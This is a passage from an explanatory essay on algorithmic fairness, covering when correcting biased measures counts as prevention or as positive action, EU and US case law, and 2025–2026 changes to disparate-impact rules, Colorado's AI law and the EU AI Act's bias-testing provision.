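American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and black patients' care cost less because they had less access to it. Removing the disparity would have raised black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

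The cost records may have been perfectly accurate, but they were a bad measure of need, which was what the health systems wanted to know. An insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending could have used the same records without making this mistake. Whether a measurement is wrong therefore depends on the choice of worthiness, w.

The remedy was to predict something closer to need. According to Chicago Booth, the program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, based on the number of active chronic conditions a patient would have. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. It may still be imperfect because it counts only diagnosed conditions, and people with poor access to care may have more undiagnosed ones.

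The earlier case of underpaid women who default more often is different because the bank's records can accurately measure default, which is what the bank wants to predict. A better target would not close the gap, so somebody would have to pay to close it.

Confusing the two cases leads to bad remedies. If the health systems had kept the cost predictions and added points for every black patient, they would have moved some healthy black patients ahead of sicker people of both races. If the bank relabelled some of women's defaults as repayments, as though they were recording errors, its model would recommend loans that the borrowers could not repay, harming them as well as the bank. Someone who corrects a wrong measurement only has to show that the new measure is better, while someone who compensates for an accurately recorded inequality also has to argue that this decision-maker should bear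 the burden.

### Three assumptions of neutrality

The distinction matters in European law because courts examine positive action much more strictly than attempts to prevent discrimination. *The Neutrality Fallacy*, by Weerts and colleagues in computer science and law, argues that people often misclassify fairness methods because they assume that data, predictive models or decision policies are neutral. The table shows how the paper classifies various methods.

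| What people assume is neutral | Prevents discrimination | Positive action, or likely to count as unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Choosing a better target, collecting data differently, or modelling how the records went wrong | Compensating for real inequalities, in some cases |
| Predictive models | Changing the training so that predictions become more accurate for a group | Adding points directly for belonging to a group |
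| Decision policies | Comparing how possible policies affect each group, and taking this into account | Explicitly preferring a group |

The paper's example of biased data is recruiters who are less likely to see ambition in a female candidate. A model trained on their decisions will copy the prejudice, so leaving the model uncorrected gives men an unfair advantage. Removing the prejudice is prevention, even though the designer has to think about gender to do it.

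Knowing when to stop correcting is harder. A method that simply equalises selection rates assumes that measurement error explains the whole gap between the groups. If the college's exam understates Q's ability by 6 points and bad schools account for the other 4 points of the gap, equalising the scores would correct the 6-point error, but the remaining 4-point adjustment might count as positive action. The data do not show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

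Predictive models can be less accurate for one group even when the data are good. Designers can try to correct this by giving the model the protected attribute or by adding extra records from an under-represented group to the training data. If the extra records make predictions better for women and no worse for men, nobody has received a preference. But if a cancer is more common in women, adding women's records makes the cancer rate higher in the training data than in the population, and the model may overestimate the risk.

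Accurate predictions do not make a decision policy neutral. Austria's employment service described its approach as objective when it gave less support to jobseekers with good short-term prospects (a probability above 66% of finding three months' work within seven months) and to those with poor long-term prospects (a probability below 25% of finding six months' work within two years). Sweden uses statistical profiling to give more support to the people with the worst prospects, so the two countries could make the same prediction about a jobseeker with poor prospects and still treat her in opposite ways.

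A policy can also be changed without involving a preference. *The Neutrality Fallacy* cites work by Samorani and colleagues on clinics that double-book appointments when they expect patients to miss them. Groups with a higher predicted risk of missing appointments waited longer. A schedule that minimised the wait of the worst-affected group reduced the disparity at a similar cost.

The examples are convincing, but the paper's categories are less distinct than the table suggests. The paper concedes that the line between prevention and positive action depends on the chosen baseline, and adds that treating present society as the baseline would be another neutrality fallacy. If so, compensating for Q's bad schools could also count as prevention, and few measures would still count as positive action. The paper therefore proposes a positive duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, similar to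 an employer's duty to accommodate disabled workers. This duty would make designers less afraid to intervene, but someone would still have to decide how much intervention it requires.

### The Breeze ruling

The Dutch dating app Breeze asked for an official opinion on this question. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), the app shows each user only a few profiles a day. Its algorithm chooses them partly by how likely two people are to match, based on their profile text and whom they have liked. It has no access to ethnicity or photographs.

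Some users complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity, and the company began to suspect that its algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often. Most of its users were light-skinned, and the company assumed that people tend to prefer dates of their own ethnicity. It asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could change the algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could go to improve dark-skinned users' chances.

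In September 2023 the Institute answered that Breeze had to act. The algorithm did not discriminate directly, since it did not use ethnicity, but it put dark-skinned users at a disadvantage, and the company had offered no justification. The Institute also decided that preventing this disadvantage would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one.

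The decision is advisory, and its factual basis is weak. The Institute accepted the company's suspicions without a statistical test. It also did not examine whether Breeze could have justified the algorithm as necessary for finding good matches, a justification that de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think is possible.

The ruling also depends on what counts as an equal position. The Institute held that users are legally free to prefer dates of a certain ethnicity. Suppose people like 20% of the light-skinned profiles they see and 15% of the dark-skinned ones, but the app shows the average light-skinned profile twice as often as the average dark-skinned one. This would be popularity bias, in which an algorithm recommends popular items even more than their popularity warrants. If the baseline is what users want, Breeze should show the light-skinned profiles only a third more often, and any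 further adjustment would be a preference for the dark-skinned ones. If the baseline is equal access to the service, it should show both equally often. *The Neutrality Fallacy* describes the company's plan as aiming for equal access, so the Institute seems to have approved a correction that goes beyond removing popularity bias.

### Is every correction a preference?

One could reject all these distinctions and say that any correction by group is a preference. Two American works that defend race-aware algorithms come close to accepting this, because both treat such methods as needing special justification. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) asks whether an employer may use race to counteract the disparity that a race-blind algorithm would produce, for example when choosing whom to promote to captain. *Affirmative Algorithms* looks for legal grounds on which designers could take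 race into account.

Applied to the college, the argument is:

1. An applicant from P with Cara's exam score of 66 gets a no-effects score of 73, while Cara gets 78.
2. The college knows only their exam scores and their ethnicity, so ethnicity explains the whole difference.
3. Rating one of two people with the same record higher because of ethnicity is a preference, whatever the purpose.
4. Therefore, the correction is a preference and must meet the same standard as any other.

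The baseline problem makes the third step more persuasive. A college that wants to favour a group can always find a baseline under which the preference no longer counts as one, so it is safer to use the recorded scores, which everyone can check. The correction also relies on an average, so, like a uniform bonus, it can fail to reach the people it is meant to help.

But the third step assumes that people with equal records are equal, which is the "what you see is what you get" assumption again. If the exam is biased against Q, ignoring ethnicity favours the applicant from P. A number that everyone can check can still be an unfair measure. The argument also does not apply to the health program's new target, because changing the target does not require giving different scores to patients with the same record.

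In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim argues that the two American works start in the wrong place, because one should first ask whether a particular use of race discriminates against anyone at all. Her main argument is that no single correct model exists before the designer considers race, so a white applicant cannot claim that he was entitled to the result of one. A designer who wants to predict "good employees" must decide whether this means productive, creative or loyal ones, which data to use, how to handle missing values and what type of model to fit. Several models may be equally accurate and still give different results for the same person.

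Kim then sorts methods by when and how they use race. If supervisors consistently give black employees worse evaluations than equally productive colleagues, an employer may remove the evaluations from the data. White employees might have done better if the evaluations had stayed in, but they have no right to an unfair advantage. She also considers it permissible to change the health program's target. At the other extreme, selecting a fixed percentage of each racial group, or adjusting scores by race until the outcomes are proportional, is probably illegal.

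Methods that use race to train a model but not to make predictions fall between these. Kim thinks many of them are lawful, but that this feature alone doesn't make them so. A racist designer could use race during training to find close proxies for it, and then exclude black applicants without giving the finished model their race.

The example of the racist designer also shows the limits of Kim's main argument. Suppose an employer has two equally accurate models and chooses one because it would lead to hiring fewer black people. This is clearly discrimination, even though no black applicant was entitled to the other model. An opponent can say that choosing a model because it would lead to hiring more black people must then be discrimination too. Kim can answer that removing an unfair obstacle differs from creating one, but she then has to explain why the obstacle is unfair, and the absence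 of a correct model doesn't explain that. She leaves such questions aside because her article is about what the law permits.

Her reply also supports the employer more than the college. The employer who discards biased evaluations applies one rule to everyone, while the college adds points to Cara's score because she belongs to Q. In Kim's classification, the college's adjustment looks more like adjusting scores by race than removing bad data, but Bothmann, Peters and Bischl would call it neutral.

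### Preserving or transforming bias

Fairness measures also contain assumptions about the baseline. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell divide them into bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures, and *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) adopts this distinction. Bias-preserving measures, such as equalized odds and predictive parity, compare predictions with real outcomes to check that errors do not fall more heavily on one group. Bias-transforming measures, such as demographic parity, are meant to change an existing inequality.

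In the earlier loan example, 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay and 50 of 100 in group B. A model that approved exactly these people would make no errors, so it would pass every bias-preserving measure. It would still fail demographic parity, because the two groups' approval rates would differ by 30 percentage points.

Bias-preserving measures therefore depend on the outcomes in the records. A program that predicted the cost of care perfectly would pass all of them when checked against cost, even if it gave sicker black patients the same scores as healthier white ones. Checking its scores against illness instead could show this disparity as a failure of predictive parity. A designer who suspects that the recorded outcome is a poor measure should replace it before choosing a fairness measure.

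The word "bias" is also misleading where a difference between groups is not an injustice, as with women's lower rate of reoffending.

The distinction also differs from the one between PA-neutrality and PA-focus. Urchs and colleagues classify the FiND world as bias-transforming because it corrects for real inequalities such as the gender pay gap, but the FiND world also satisfies the strong reading of neutrality. The college's no-effects scores and a further 3-point bonus for Q are both bias-transforming, but only the bonus counts as PA-focus.

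Urchs and colleagues chose a bias-preserving standard to study how Google and publication databases represent professors at German universities. They found no overt discrimination, although male professors had more search results. They argue that a bias-transforming standard requires an ideal world to compare results with. They add that people with different values would describe different ideals, and that no dataset could fully capture any of them.

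This is a good reason to be cautious about any particular ideal, but it does not make the present world a neutral baseline. Using it as the baseline is easier to defend for a search engine, whose users mostly want to find what exists, than for a college, whose decisions affect who gets an education and therefore the inequalities that appear in later records.

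## What European and American law allows

The law limits how far an organisation can act on the baseline it has chosen. Courts in the EU and the United States both start from treating individuals equally and require a justification for any preference, but they accept different justifications. American rules have also changed quickly since April 2025.

### Four judgments about jobs

The EU's equality directives let member states adopt positive action, but the only form they require is a duty to accommodate disabled people. National law determines whether a private company may use positive action, and *The Neutrality Fallacy* notes that some countries leave the private sector out. The EU's Court of Justice generally treats quotas as an exception to equal treatment. It set the limits mainly in four cases about women in public employment.

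In *Kalanke* (1995), two employees of Bremen's parks department were finalists for a job as section manager. Brems (1995) reports in *Case Law* that management wanted to promote Eckhard Kalanke, but gave priority to Heike Glissmann after the staff committee objected. The European Court of Justice rejected the rule behind this decision because giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" replaces equal opportunity with an equal result (*Case C-450/93*).

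In *Marschall* (*Case C-409/95*, 1997), a German teacher lost a promotion under a similar rule. The authorities had rated him and a female candidate as equally qualified, and there were fewer women than men in the pay bracket. This time the European Court of Justice accepted the rule, because it allowed an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour.

In *Badeck* (2000), the court let a German state set a minimum percentage of women for some academic posts, based on women's share of graduates or students in each discipline. It again required an objective assessment of every candidate's situation.

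*Abrahamsson* (2000) involved a Swedish rule that let universities appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. The court struck it down.

Together, these cases allow an employer to prefer a candidate from an under-represented group under three conditions:

1. The candidates are similarly qualified.
2. The preference is not automatic. Someone must assess each candidate individually, and a "saving clause" must allow the other candidate to win.
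3. The preference is proportionate to the under-representation it is meant to reduce.

The court accepted the rule in *Marschall* on the ground that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes. On this view, the preference partly corrects a bias that would otherwise decide the tie. A preference could also correct bias against a woman rated slightly less qualified, if stereotypes had lowered her rating, but *Abrahamsson* leaves little room for that argument unless she can show that the assessment was wrong.

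The European Court of Justice is more lenient about outreach and training, which help people compete for jobs without deciding who gets them. It is stricter about payments made after the harm. In *Griesmar* (2001), it rejected a French pension bonus for mothers in the civil service because extra money at retirement did nothing about the obstacles they had faced during their careers.

### Cut-offs and score bands in Europe

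Suppose an employer uses a model to score applicants, and hires women who score above 0.85 and men who score above 0.9. It will hire a woman at 0.86 and reject a man at 0.89. If the score is a fair measure of merit, this is the kind of preference the court rejected in *Abrahamsson*.

Building the preference into the model would not avoid the legal problem. When base rates differ between groups, a constraint that enforces demographic parity or equalized odds also makes the model treat similarly qualified people differently. *The Neutrality Fallacy* calls the result a "hidden" quota and concludes that such methods are unlikely to survive in court.

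The employer has a better defence if it can show that biased ratings by supervisors have lowered women's scores by 0.05, because the adjustment then prevents discrimination. A gap between men's and women's average scores would not be enough evidence.

A tie-break within a score band is the most promising form of preference. For example, the employer could treat a man and a woman as equally qualified if their scores differ by at most 0.05, and then prefer the woman. The court's test can apply to models only with some such band, because models almost never produce exact ties. Officials who grade people on a short scale produce many, but a model might give one candidate 0.881 and another 0.884.

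The hard part is justifying the width of the band. Such a tie-break works like a bonus, so a court could describe the rule as either a lawful tie-break or an unlawful preference. The employer would want to show that a difference of 0.05 has no practical importance, which is harder if the model is very accurate.

The saving clause also rules out leaving the decision to software. A person has to be able to notice, for example, that a rejected man has relevant experience the model didn't take into account, and to change the result. Merely signing off on the software's result is unlikely to be enough. In *Schufa* (2023), a data protection case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

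These limits affect the strong reading of neutrality as well as PA-focus. In the college example, Ben's real prediction is 74 and Cara's is 70, but Cara gets 78 once the college removes every effect of ethnicity. If a court measured merit by the real predictions, admitting Cara over Ben would look like *Abrahamsson*. The college would have to persuade the court that the no-effects scores measure merit better, which would probably be easier for points lost to a biased exam than for points lost to a bad school. All four judgments concerned sex and employment, so applying them to ethnicity and education is partly guesswork.

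### Strict scrutiny in the United States

The US Constitution guarantees everyone equal protection of the laws. When a public body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny: the body must have a compelling interest, and the classification must be narrowly tailored to it. Courts apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex. A city may therefore find it easier to justify a preference for women than one for black applicants, although the country adopted the guarantee after the Civil War mainly to protect black Americans.

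In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the admissions systems of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard is private, but because it accepts federal money, a statute holds it to the same standard as a public university. The majority objected that courts could not measure goals such as training future leaders, that the racial categories were crude, and that the preferences had no end date. It also reasoned that when places are limited, favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others.

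Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, as long as they connect it to her own character or abilities. An American college could give Cara credit for teaching herself calculus when her school did not offer it, but it could not give her 8 points because members of her race lose 8 points on average. The majority's objection to treating people as representatives of a group applies to a calculated correction as much as to a round-number bonus.

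A 1991 amendment to Title VII also forbids employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", or use different cut-offs, on the basis of any attribute the statute lists. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* gives the example of a city that promotes firefighters on the basis of a written test and a field test. Suppose the written test predicts success well only for white candidates and the field test only for the others. Weighting the tests 75:25 for white candidates and 25:75 for everyone else could improve the city's predictions for both groups, but it would be illegal.

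The ban would therefore rule out the race-aware prediction that Kleinberg and colleagues argue for if a hiring model counts as an employment-related test, which is an open question. Courts have not treated all attributes alike. They have allowed a fitness test that required thirty push-ups from men and fourteen from women because they considered the two standards equally demanding.

### Is a fairness constraint affirmative action?

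Much of the American debate centers on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones, and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that doing so for this reason was itself racial discrimination. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a suit.

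Scholars disagree about whether *Ricci* threatens fairness methods. If any decision made with racial results in mind needs this strong basis in evidence, then a designer who adds a fairness constraint to a model risks liability. But the Court also wrote that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's candidates had already studied for the exam and taken it. A designer who compares models before anyone applies takes no result away from anyone, which supports Kim's view that many race-aware design choices are not affirmative action.

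Other legal scholars accept the label and look for a justification in cases about government contracts. In those cases, courts have allowed public bodies to use race, even in explicit numbers, to remedy discrimination they were responsible for. *Students for Fair Admissions* did not rule out such remedies.

A public college that could prove that its own tutors had discriminated unlawfully might therefore be allowed to correct for the 3 points that members of Q lose on the course, but not for the effect of their lower entrance scores. This correction comes close to removing only the direct effect, so Ann and Ben would still take both places, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to separating direct from indirect effects would apply.

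The table gives the likely answers for a preference by race or ethnicity. Most are predictions, since courts have decided few cases about algorithms.

| Method | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a biased target and use one rule for everyone | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Prefer the group within a narrow score band | Possibly lawful, with a saving clause | Probably unlawful |
| Add points or lower the cut-off for the group | Probably unlawful | Unlawful for college admissions and employment tests |
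| Remove all effects by adjusting scores by group | Uncertain | Probably unlawful |

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include liability for disparate impact (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Disparate impact is the US counterpart of indirect discrimination.

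Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so a rejected job applicant can still sue an employer for disparate impact. But agencies can change their own regulations. In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

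Protection against disparate impact was more vulnerable in credit than in employment, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention it explicitly. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had contained an "effects test" for lenders since 1977, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it in a final rule (2026). The rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, also covers special-purpose credit programmes and statements that discourage people from applying. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

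The change to special-purpose credit programmes matters most for compensation. These programmes had let lenders offer loans to groups that had trouble getting credit, which made them the clearest legal route to PA-focus in American lending. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes the new rule as prohibiting or restricting programmes that select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. A bank that wants to bring more women into business can still advertise to them, but has much less freedom to reserve loans for them.

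Federal credit policy has therefore moved away from both PA-focus and the strong reading of neutrality, which counts an attribute's indirect effects. The remaining duty is roughly to leave out the attribute and any deliberate substitute for it. This may not last, because on 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) reports the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent the plaintiffs.

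States can also enforce their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in areas including lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). One state's law may therefore require a nationwide lender to control disparities there that federal regulators would ignore.

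A separate order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they should not favour. This neutrality differs from PA-neutrality, and the order does not regulate how banks score applicants, but it could affect how developers train models to answer questions about groups. Recommending extra help for an under-represented group may be the kind of judgement the order is meant to exclude, whereas correctly explaining when a synagogue may hire only Jews is a statement of the law.

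### Colorado's law and its repeal

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The company xAI sued to stop it, and in April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the suit, alleging that the law violated equal protection. As Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* summarises it, the government's main argument ran roughly as follows:

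1. The law made companies liable for unequal outcomes on the basis of "statistics alone".
2. To avoid liability, companies would have to adjust their models with race, sex and similar attributes in mind.
3. In hiring or admissions, an adjustment that helps one group takes places from another.
4. Therefore, the law compelled companies to discriminate.

The first step is doubtful because the law defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so a company with a good justification for a disparity could have defended it. The third step does not cover every adjustment, since the health program's new target favoured sicker patients of any race.

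The argument is stronger where accurate records show different base rates, because a cautious company might equalise outcomes just to avoid a lawsuit, even if it could justify the gap. How much this matters depends on how clearly the law describes an acceptable justification.

The Justice Department also challenged an exemption in the Colorado act, arguing that it authorised discrimination. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the exemption covered systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. But a system can expand a pool without preferring anyone in it, and the EU's court generally accepts outreach for that reason.

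Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and that it applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the requirement for companies to run risk management programmes.

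Companies must instead tell people when they use automated tools in important decisions. If a tool materially influences a decision against someone, an employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role, CFO Dive reports. Developers and users can still be liable under existing anti-discrimination law in proportion to their fault, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

An explanation will help a woman correct a mistake in her file, but it is much less useful for detecting discrimination, because she cannot tell from her own case how the tool treats similar men. Detecting discrimination would require comparing many applicants, and the new law drops the general duty that gave companies a reason to make that comparison.

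### Testing for discrimination without the data

To make that comparison, a company needs to know each applicant's group. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a European bank can usually check its model for sex discrimination more easily than for ethnic discrimination.

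The EU's AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems a limited permission to use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The European Commission had proposed relaxing the standard from strict necessity to necessity. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping strict necessity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the legislators restored the strict standard.

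A company that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. It limits reuse of the data and applies strong security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people see the data.
4. It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them access it.
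5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. It records why the processing was strictly necessary.

These conditions suit a single audit but fit warping badly, because a bank that warps each new applicant's features needs her ethnicity for every decision. The bank could argue that it corrects the bias anew with each application, but the duty to delete the data suggests that the legislators had a temporary use in mind. The fourth condition may also make it difficult to give the data to an outside auditor, whose findings people might trust more than the bank's own.

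Permission to use the data does not make the resulting correction lawful. If an audit finds that a hiring model gives members of an ethnic minority lower scores, the employer must still comply with non-discrimination law when it changes the model.

The permission also applies well before the main duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but the same regulation delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For other systems, Article 4a states that it creates no duty to test.

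American lenders face a similar problem. With narrow exceptions, Regulation B stops them from asking about race or sex for loans other than mortgages. They can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but errors tend to hide disparities. In the earlier loan example, the bank approved 76% of group A and 55% of group B, a gap of 21 percentage points. Suppose it has to guess who belongs to each group, and that 90% of the people it labels A and 80% of those it labels B really belong there. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the rates it sees are

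labelled A: 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 55 = 73.9%

labelled B: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 76 = 59.2%

The measured gap is less than 15 points, so the bank could miss almost a third of the disparity.

Federal law requires mortgage lenders to ask for and report applicants' race and sex, so they have the data, but they struggle with what to do with the results. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

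This overstates the conflict when a lender can reduce a disparity with a change that applies to everyone. For instance, it might count regular rent payments as evidence of reliability, which could help applicants who have never had a loan. *Ricci* suggests making such changes before using the model on real applicants. But if only a lower cut-off for black applicants would work, the lender cannot use one and has to defend the disparity as necessary for its business.
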